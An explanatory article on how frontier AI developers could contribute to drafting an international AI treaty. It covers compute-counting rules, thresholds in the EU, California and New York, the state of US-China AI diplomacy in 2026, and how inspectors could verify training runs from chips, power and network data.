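# Roles frontier AI developers could play in drafting an international AI agreement

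## What an AI agreement would have to settle, and who drafts it

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which governments promise to limit how companies and state laboratories build the most capable AI systems, and let one another check that they do. No such treaty exists. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it doesn't cap training or provide for inspections. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents. Researchers outside government have written draft texts detailed enough to show what negotiators would have to decide and whose knowledge each decision would need.

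Frontier developers have much of that knowledge. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability.

### The vocabulary

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does its tasks well. The largest models have trillions of weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so most frontier developers guard them closely. Some developers give theirs away, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

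Training a model takes arithmetic, which engineers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, under a stated rule about what counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some rule applies.

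Compute appeals to treaty drafters because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can count, whereas "dangerous capability" is very hard to define in a legal text. A government would begin with a declaration, a formal statement of its chips, sites or training runs. Verification is whatever the other parties then do to find out whether the declaration is true, and it matters because a declaration that nobody can check is worth very little between rivals.

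### How states write a technical treaty

States make treaties. Their delegations negotiate a text, adopt it as final and sign it. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, and the treaty takes effect once enough states have done so. Companies have no vote at any stage.

Drafters usually split a treaty that depends on technology into a main text, which holds the promises, and technical annexes, which hold the definitions, numbers and procedures. The parties can often amend the annexes without renegotiating the whole treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves most details to annexes that it only sketches. It keeps its numbers in the main text for clarity, but notes that a real treaty would plausibly put them elsewhere. It cites as precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which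 left the specifics of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Annexes can also change after a treaty is signed. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a conference of all the parties would adopt and revise them on the recommendation of an executive council. The head of the technical secretariat could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. For as long as the treaty lasted, diplomats and lawyers would need help with this work from people who know how a training run behaves.

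A company can take part at this stage by invitation. Its engineers might advise a national delegation, which keeps the right to speak and decide but may show its advisers how it intends to bargain. A company or trade association might attend as an observer, able to listen and circulate papers. Company staff might sit on a technical panel that recommends wording for an annex. A company might also host a trial inspection at a real site to test a procedure before negotiators write it into an agreement. All of these roles are still hypothetical for a treaty limiting advanced AI, since no government has opened negotiations on one.

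### A draft to work from

The text by Scher and colleagues is a useful running example because it tries to cover everything. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement, but neither government has endorsed it.

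An Executive Council would sit at the top, with those two countries as its first members. Others could join later, but membership would be kept small so that the council could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. States in the coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

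Most of the checking would focus on chips. Governments would first have to find existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, challenge inspections (on-demand inspections of suspected sites) and their own intelligence agencies. They would track new chips from the factory onward. Then they would monitor what the chips do, starting with whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. Research leaves fewer physical traces, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor it. For countries that stayed outside the agreement, the proposal includes export controls, sanctions, and disruption of superintelligence projects "if needed".

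Scher and colleagues propose a global agreement led by the United States and China because they think a narrower pause would gain too little time. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They expect that the two countries, if determined, could together bring in nearly everyone else or suppress rival projects. This is the least supported step in the plan, because it relies on the two countries' general influence and on other governments coming to share Scher and colleagues' view of the risk.

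The paper acknowledges that its proposed agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. It also concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Governments may well prefer something much milder, such as declarations without a cap, but that would raise most of the same drafting questions.

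### What a drafter has to decide

An agreement that limits training runs would have to define "training run". The definition in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft includes the initial training on large datasets, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts) and large automated searches that update the weights. If a definition left one of these out, a developer could move its work there. Frontier developers know which of them use the most compute today and which probably will next year, while outsiders have to infer it.

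Drafters need much less help from developers to write limits on hardware. The same draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility. A drafter can work out that threshold from chip specifications and prices. Limits on research are harder to write than either. The draft's list of frontier methods includes model architectures, data curation and training algorithms, and the current versions of these are trade secrets. A drafter would need a developer's help to describe them precisely, but a precise description would reveal the secrets.

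An agreement would have to set the amount of compute above which its rules apply. Developers know how much compute their past models took, but Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some notable models because the companies had not published the data. They write that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce something dangerous, and they chose a low threshold for that reason. Developers' records of how capability grew with compute would help in estimating that amount, but they would not be enough to determine it.

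*What is exempt.* The If Anyone Builds It draft would let two-thirds of the council grant exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Carmakers and hospitals can explain their own needs at least as well as OpenAI can, but the drafter needs frontier developers to help judge whether a large training run carried out under a medical exemption could also produce a capable general-purpose model.

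Who inspects is mostly a political question. Scher and colleagues give special weight to independent checking by the United States and China, on the grounds that neither would trust anyone else to do it. The If Anyone Builds It draft instead proposes a new international agency under a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority vote of the council would be needed to approve a challenge inspection. Governments can choose between these options without information from developers. Developers' knowledge matters once inspectors are on site and have to learn what the chips are doing, though chipmakers, data-center builders and electricity companies also know part of the answer.

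An agreement would have to settle what developers can keep secret. The If Anyone Builds It draft would require extensive disclosure. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to give the agency all the training code and supervised access to all the data. The agency could then ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, including the finished model. It would keep this material confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would give every party enough information to judge the finding. Code, data and weights together are more or less a company's whole product. Developers are best placed to say which disclosures would let a rival copy their work, but they have an obvious reason to say that all of them would.

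### Where the diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no government has raised questions like these in negotiations. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and the last two meetings produced announcements about AI.

Economic officials prepared the September one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the Sunday before it and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Trump lowered expectations a few days later, saying that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

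On September 25 the White House nevertheless announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a channel through which the two countries could contact each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which matches almost phrase for phrase, except that the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" throughout. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it. The difference hardly matters in a summit announcement, but it would determine what a treaty applied to, because other drafters reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond today's systems.

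The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts saw value in the working groups it created. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the AI safety channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

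Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10. He expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command and to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

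Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the word "guardrails" does not appear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke out against global regulation of AI that day. It would therefore be a mistake to read "minimum guardrails" as the outline of a treaty.

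Bessent described the most specific commitment a day later. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment concerns how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit what anyone may train. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

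According to these reports, the participants in the talks are government officials, but developers may have advised either side in private. Even a modest dialogue would soon need the companies, because they run many of the pre-release tests that Bessent wants to compare, and a government can warn a rival about an incident inside a company only after someone there has told it.

A treaty with thresholds and inspections would need far more from frontier AI developers. The firms that could best tell a drafter where to put a threshold, an exemption or a secrecy rule also stand to gain or lose the most from where it goes. Governments would find it hard to write the text without these firms' advice, but it would be risky to accept that advice on trust.

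## Counting training compute and setting a threshold

Drafters who choose a compute threshold also have to specify how to count training compute. Engineers estimate it either from the model's design or from the hardware. Both methods need figures that the developer records but outsiders usually have to guess.

### Two ways of counting

To count from the model, an engineer needs the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and the number of tokens, which are the words or fragments of words in the training text. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, that gives:

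training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In its guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out only a small part of the arithmetic. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

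Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. A model that has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Someone who knew the total parameter count but not the active count might estimate 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twenty times too high.

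To count from the hardware, the engineer multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

Utilization, the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, can decide whether a law applies to a training run. For example, a developer might use 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, with each chip having a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. At full utilization, the chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. At 35% they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26, and at 25% about 9.7 × 10^25, so a law with a 10^26 threshold would apply only in the first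 case. An observer who counted the chips, read the specification sheet and timed the run could not tell the two cases apart. The run would reach the threshold at just under 26% utilization, and normally only the developer measures utilization that closely.

A treaty could leave out utilization and limit the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and running time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute describes the hardware method this way, as chip-days multiplied by peak operations, and suggests it for a first rough estimate. (The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.) This calculation would overstate the compute used in most runs by a factor of about two to five, so the threshold would have to be higher to match. The limit would also favor developers that get the most work out of each chip. But inspectors could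 check compliance without the developer's logs, which may be worth the loss of accuracy.

Even peak speed varies, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. An H100-type chip is typically twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector has to know which format the run used. Where a chip handles several formats at once and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest, which errs toward a higher count.

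### What to include

Neither formula specifies which computing belongs in the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only computing that directly changes the finished model's weights. Most of the disputes are about computing that contributes to capabilities without directly changing those weights.

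Excluding failed runs is the least contested choice. Developers train many small models to test ideas before a large run, and they abandon some larger runs too. The Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all leave this work out because, although people learn from it, the final model inherits none of its weights. Leaving it out lowers the developer's count, and only the developer knows by how much. The exclusion is reasonable as long as the final model doesn't build on weights from the excluded runs. If a developer starts the final run from an experiment's weights, the experiment's compute counts under the Commission's rule, but an outsider would need the developer's records to notice.

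Repeating work after chip failures makes a smaller difference. The run restarts from its last saved checkpoint, and the repeated training adds to the hardware count but not to the model count. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced the utilization of Meta's Llama 3 run by only about 1%.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count because it has three steps. The model makes many attempts at a task, something grades them, and training then shifts the weights toward the attempts that scored well. A developer would get its lowest figure by counting only the last step. The Commission's general rule seems to include the attempts, but it expressly excludes the compute used to train reward models, the separate models that do the grading. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy writers at Google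 DeepMind, points out that training a reward model can involve millions of sample responses. The developer will have records of all three steps, though perhaps not under headings that match a treaty's.

The Commission and at least part of the industry disagreed about whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The Commission counts all of it, including the computing behind samples the developer discards. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argued that developers seldom use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the computing behind the part they do use. The final rule doesn't require them to isolate it, because the discarded part counts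 too, but they do need logs of the jobs that generated the data.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute, and calls that an extreme case. The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic dataset. A developer that buys text generated by another company's model knows how many tokens it received but not how much compute each one took.

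Distillation leaves a bigger gap. A small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and training the student can take very little compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute budget. The Commission does not add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes an earlier, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed that clause.

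The omission does limited damage under a disclosure law, because the teacher usually crosses the threshold itself and its developer has to report it. It would matter much more under a cap on new training, because thousands of people already hold copies of powerful open-weight models and could use them to teach new models whose own training stayed under the limit. Scher and colleagues' FLOP count alone wouldn't prevent this, but they would also restrict monitored training runs to approved techniques, so their technical body could keep distillation off the list.

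A developer's compute count is lowest if each round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is counted separately. California's SB 53 adds the compute from later rounds to that of the original run. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead gave fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the California Assembly's analysis. In the EU, a firm that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to a guide to the Act by the law firm Freshfields. The industry submission points out that the modifier may not know the original figure, which "could be highly sensitive information".

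Scher and colleagues would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. They intend this limit mainly for models that exist before the agreement starts, since governments can't recall weights that anyone can download but can try to prevent large improvements to them. Their article on training applies the limit to each run and does not say whether compute from successive runs counts together. A developer might try five runs just below the limit, although inspectors would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP.

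Developers have reason to want a discount for low-precision arithmetic, since an 8-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one. But the Forum's brief recommends counting every operation equally, and the Commission adopted the same rule. Erben and colleagues show that a discount based on the energy an experimental one-bit method uses would cut the multiplier in the model formula from 6 to about 0.16. Scher and colleagues rule out any discount by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full and 32-bit operations count as more than one each.

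Finally, a developer could divide a run among several sites, cloud companies or partner firms. Each cloud company would see only its own part, but the developer would know that the parts belonged together. Counting compute by site or firm would undercount the run, so the rule should count it by model. The drafter would still have to decide how to count models assembled from other models. If ten models of 10^25 FLOP each go into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10^25 rather than 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way but had seen no evidence that anyone did. The Forum would count all the compute once the parts have trained together.

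### The thresholds so far

Two American state laws and one European law use compute thresholds for the most capable models, though the New York law does not take effect until January 2027. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is only a proposal.

| Text | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce risks | All computing that adds to capabilities before release, including private synthetic data but not the training of teachers or reward models |
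| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with more duties for firms above $500 million in revenue | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as in California | Original run plus later training |
| Draft agreement | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above the first; a ban on post-training above the second and on all training above the third | Every process that optimizes the weights, with no discount for low precision |

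Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's rule, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's. The two are now close because New York moved toward California. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Cooley reports that the amendment also removed an earlier requirement that a model cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill published by the New York State Senate covers a company that has started a training run and intends to pass 10^26 FLOP, so a developer cannot wait for the final total before it complies.

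The draft agreement would prohibit training runs a hundred times smaller than those California begins to regulate, at 10^26. The thresholds can reasonably differ because setting them wrongly has different consequences. If California's is too low, a few more companies have to publish documents, whereas a treaty that bans training above the wrong threshold either stops useful work or permits what its parties most feared. Anyone who proposes copying 10^26 into a treaty because legislators have already accepted it should explain why a threshold chosen for disclosure rules would suit a ban.

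The number is also hard to justify scientifically. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Erben and colleagues agree with critics who say neither the American nor the European figure has a clear scientific justification.

### What developers contributed to the counting rules

The Forum's members are the companies that would do the counting, so its brief is the developers' own work. The brief says that its principles rest on "expert consensus" but doesn't name the experts or publish data. Several of the principles are sensible and would be hard for an outsider to devise. For example, one excludes recomputation, where a developer calculates some intermediate results twice to save memory, because this adds operations without improving the model. Other principles mainly save the companies work.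 When several versions of a model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one about every six months, and would let the developer decide which is best.

The Commission asked for advice more openly. Its AI Office held a consultation in April 2025, and the consultation document, posted by Open Future (2025), lists how to estimate training compute among the points the guidelines were to clarify. The final guidelines match the Forum's brief on recomputation, abandoned experiments and number precision. They also count private synthetic data, which the brief doesn't mention, and they allow more error. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, while the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgment, within 30%. For the worked run above, a developer that reported 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP could be within the Commission's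 margin even if the true figure was 1.26 × 10^26.

The overlap doesn't prove that the Forum persuaded anyone. The Commission also had advice from fifteen outside experts, and engineers might arrive at the same rule on recomputation independently. Between the preliminary and final versions, the Commission did raise the level at which it begins to treat a model as general-purpose from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. Many developers would welcome that change.

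The industry submission also asked for the threshold for systemic risk to rise from 10^25 to 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommended the same increase, on the grounds that the lower figure would catch too many older models for officials to examine properly. Their support is useful because they are outside the companies, but it isn't fully independent. They write that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. They had little choice but to rely on developers for facts, because among the firms that had recently released reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods.

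### Is compute still a good proxy?

Compute matters to a drafter only as a proxy for what a model can do. Capabilities would be a more direct measure, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the main reason for using a proxy, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

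Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is for running models and combines cheaper chips, smaller models and better training, so a drafter can't just divide a training threshold by 13 each year. But a fixed threshold would clearly allow more capable models over time. For illustration, if training became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would after two years allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start.

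Reinforcement learning creates a different problem, because some FLOP now add much more capability than others. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training on large datasets took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Its main example of the change is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model which Epoch AI thinks was built on GPT-4o. On a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored 77% at its high setting, against 48% for GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but this is Epoch AI's best guess, because OpenAI has not published the figures. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer.

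DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because more of its record is public. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. A threshold on total training FLOP would barely reflect this improvement, which users would certainly notice.

A model can also gain capability after training ends, by working longer on each question, generating several answers and choosing among them, or using a web browser and a programming environment. None of this adds to training compute. Erben and colleagues regard these gains as outside the scope of a threshold for developers because they happen downstream. That is a fair way to divide responsibilities in European law, but it would poorly suit a treaty meant to prevent dangerous capabilities, whatever produced them.

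Defenders of compute thresholds usually claim only that they work as a first filter. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper that shares its short title and one author with the European study, takes this position. Crossing the threshold would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would inform what the developer has to do next. On this view, a threshold can misjudge many models and still be useful, provided the most capable ones are usually above it. Epoch AI also accepts a version of this view, and expects the most capable models to remain among those trained with the most compute.

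This defense works for the laws in the table but is much weaker for a ban, which has no second stage to correct mistakes. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly. Their low threshold leaves a buffer against better algorithms, but the buffer lasts only if their restrictions on research hold. Those restrictions are the hardest part of their plan to verify.

Indexing the threshold, which means changing it by a formula, can help only after the drafters decide what it should track. If the aim is to find the leading ten or twenty models, the threshold has to rise. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate a threshold reviewed every six months must allow for a doubling between reviews. If the aim is to keep a given capability out of reach, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient,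 so one formula can't serve both aims. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, but warn that a leading company could then move it by choosing what to disclose. A threshold set this way also wouldn't account for gains in efficiency.

A capability trigger, used in addition to the compute threshold, would cover a model that performed well in tests even if its compute was low. Similarly, the European Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. The industry submission instead proposed capability tests as an alternative to the threshold, which could exempt a developer whose model exceeds it. Tests also go out of date quickly as models reach the top scores, and they come too late to be used in deciding whether a training run may start.

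Review clauses let someone change the threshold when the evidence changes. In the EU, the Commission can do this through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that provision to meet objections, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Erben and colleagues lean toward continuous review by a permanent body with its own technical staff. It would cost more than a committee that meets twice a year, but its staff would depend less on developers to explain what had changed. A permanent body is probably the better model for a treaty, since some of the evidence will be about methods invented after the parties sign.

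### Checking a developer's figure

Today's laws rely largely on developers to report their own training compute. *FLOP around and find out*, a forum post on estimating the size of training runs from outside, says that existing thresholds "rest entirely on AI developers' self-reports" and that a treaty between rivals could not work that way.

The easiest check is to ask the developer for both calculations. A developer that understates its utilization would also have to invent matching parameter and token counts that fit the model it eventually releases. Regulators can add a third estimate based on the run's electricity use. However, honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. In the worked run, 25% and 35% utilization give totals that differ by a factor of 1.4. Comparing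 the estimates would therefore expose a large lie, but it couldn't show whether this run was above or below 10^26.

Chipmakers can supply two of the four hardware numbers. They know the peak speed of each product and how many they sold to whom, although chips may change hands or sit idle afterward. Cloud companies know more from their billing and performance records, which show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Without detailed activity data, these records give only an upper limit on the run's compute, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The check is weaker when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, or when the developer has spread the work across several clouds. Erben and colleagues add that about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help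 from other governments to get the records. A treaty could provide that help.

Belfield suggests anonymized usage reports from large data centers. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, another forum post, proposes building a common measurement standard on the activity counters that current chips already have. Inspectors could eventually use this to measure utilization, but they would still need some assurance that the chip's owner had not altered the readings.

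Independent estimators start from public information. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains how the group estimates training compute for its database of notable models, often because developers haven't reported it clearly. Scher and colleagues used this database to compare their thresholds with existing models. Estimators can also use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute it probably needed, and flag models that score suspiciously well for their declared compute. This method was more convincing when nearly all capability came from pre-training. A distilled model, or one trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, may look suspicious even if its developer reported honestly.

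For the worked run, chip sales and cloud records might establish the 50,000 chips, their peak speed and the 90 days. Utilization could still be anywhere from 20% to 60%, which puts the total between 7.8 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A drafter could settle such cases by having the treaty presume 60% utilization unless the developer opened its logs to inspectors and showed a lower figure. The developer would still control the utilization data, but it would no longer benefit from withholding them.

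## Reading a data center: chips, power and networks

An inspector checking a developer's declaration about a training run visits a data center, which has rows of computers, a large electricity supply and a cooling plant. The data center may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents out the chips. The inspector has to work out whether the equipment could have done the declared computation, and whether it could also have done much more.

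### What each fact about a site reveals

The number and type of chips set an upper limit on what a site can compute. An inspector would take the operator's list and check it against the racks, reading the unique identifiers on a random sample of chips. The count can overstate what the site does, because some chips will be spare or broken. The type can mislead too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that some chips sold for running finished models can also train new ones. (Both were writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scher later led the draft agreement described earlier.)

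A data center's network limits what its chips can do together. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates to its weights, so they need very fast links. A finished model can answer users from groups of a few dozen to a few hundred chips, with little communication between groups. A site with slow links between groups is therefore poorly equipped for a large training run. Fast links are much weaker evidence that a site is used for training, since the owner may have installed them only to keep that option open. Engineers are also finding ways to train with less communication, so a rule based on today's networks could become outdated.

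Power and cooling give a rough check on the evidence from chips and networks. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the readings from the power supply and the cooling plant should agree. The size of the supply limits how many chips can run at once, and the actual power draw shows how heavily they are being used. But a new site may have a grid connection sized for chips that its owner hasn't bought yet. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison is difficult when a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

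Outside observers have the most difficulty determining what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips start and stop together. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B, this made the data center's power draw jump by tens of megawatts. Serving users generally uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than training does. Scher and Thiergart use illustrative figures of 40% for training and 20% for serving, because companies seldom publish the real ones.

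Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving users, because chips run the same computation to generate attempts at training tasks as to answer users. A power meter can't show whether the outputs go to customers or back into training.

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code to watch the site run a known job and record its pattern of power use and network traffic as a reference. If later readings matched, the inspector wouldn't need to see the code again. They think this could be ready in under two years, but they don't know how stable the patterns are. The operator would also have to repeat the exercise for each new kind of job, which could happen often at a frontier developer.

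### How much a 100-megawatt site can train

Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt supply and uses chips like Nvidia's H100. Each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. (Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s works out to 1.3 kilowatts per chip.) Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it.

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 71,400 chips

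71,400 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 40% ≈ 2.86 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ 2.86 × 10^19 FLOP per second ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days

A site with about 71,000 chips could reach California's reporting threshold in under six weeks, or in 27 days at 60% utilization, the top of the usual range. This calculation gives an upper limit on training at the site, which may spend the whole year serving users instead. A drafter can do it without asking the developer for information.

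The drafter can also run the calculation backward to decide which sites must be declared. If the treaty is meant to cover any site that could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, the threshold is about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts at 40% utilization, or about 5,300 chips and 7.4 megawatts at 60%. The lower threshold is better, because missing a capable site is a worse mistake than collecting an unnecessary declaration.

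A limit in megawatts would need frequent revision because chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. After two years, a 2.9-megawatt site could do what had needed 7.4 megawatts. It would be safer to set the limit by the chips' combined peak speed, here 5.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and to use power only to identify buildings to ask about. Many of those buildings would be irrelevant. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts and that more than 80% of data-center power goes to work other than AI. Both estimates predate much of the recent building boom.

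The rule also has to cover runs a developer splits across several data centers, as Google did with its early Gemini models. The combined speed should include every site one company owns or rents, and the level for a single site should be well below the one-site figure.

Site power is hardly any use for checking compliance with a cap as low as the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP. About 53 chips drawing 74 kilowatts could reach that cap in a year at 60% utilization. This makes the *If Anyone Builds It* draft's limit of 16 H100s outside declared facilities look less arbitrary. At 40% utilization, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, and about five years to reach 10^24.

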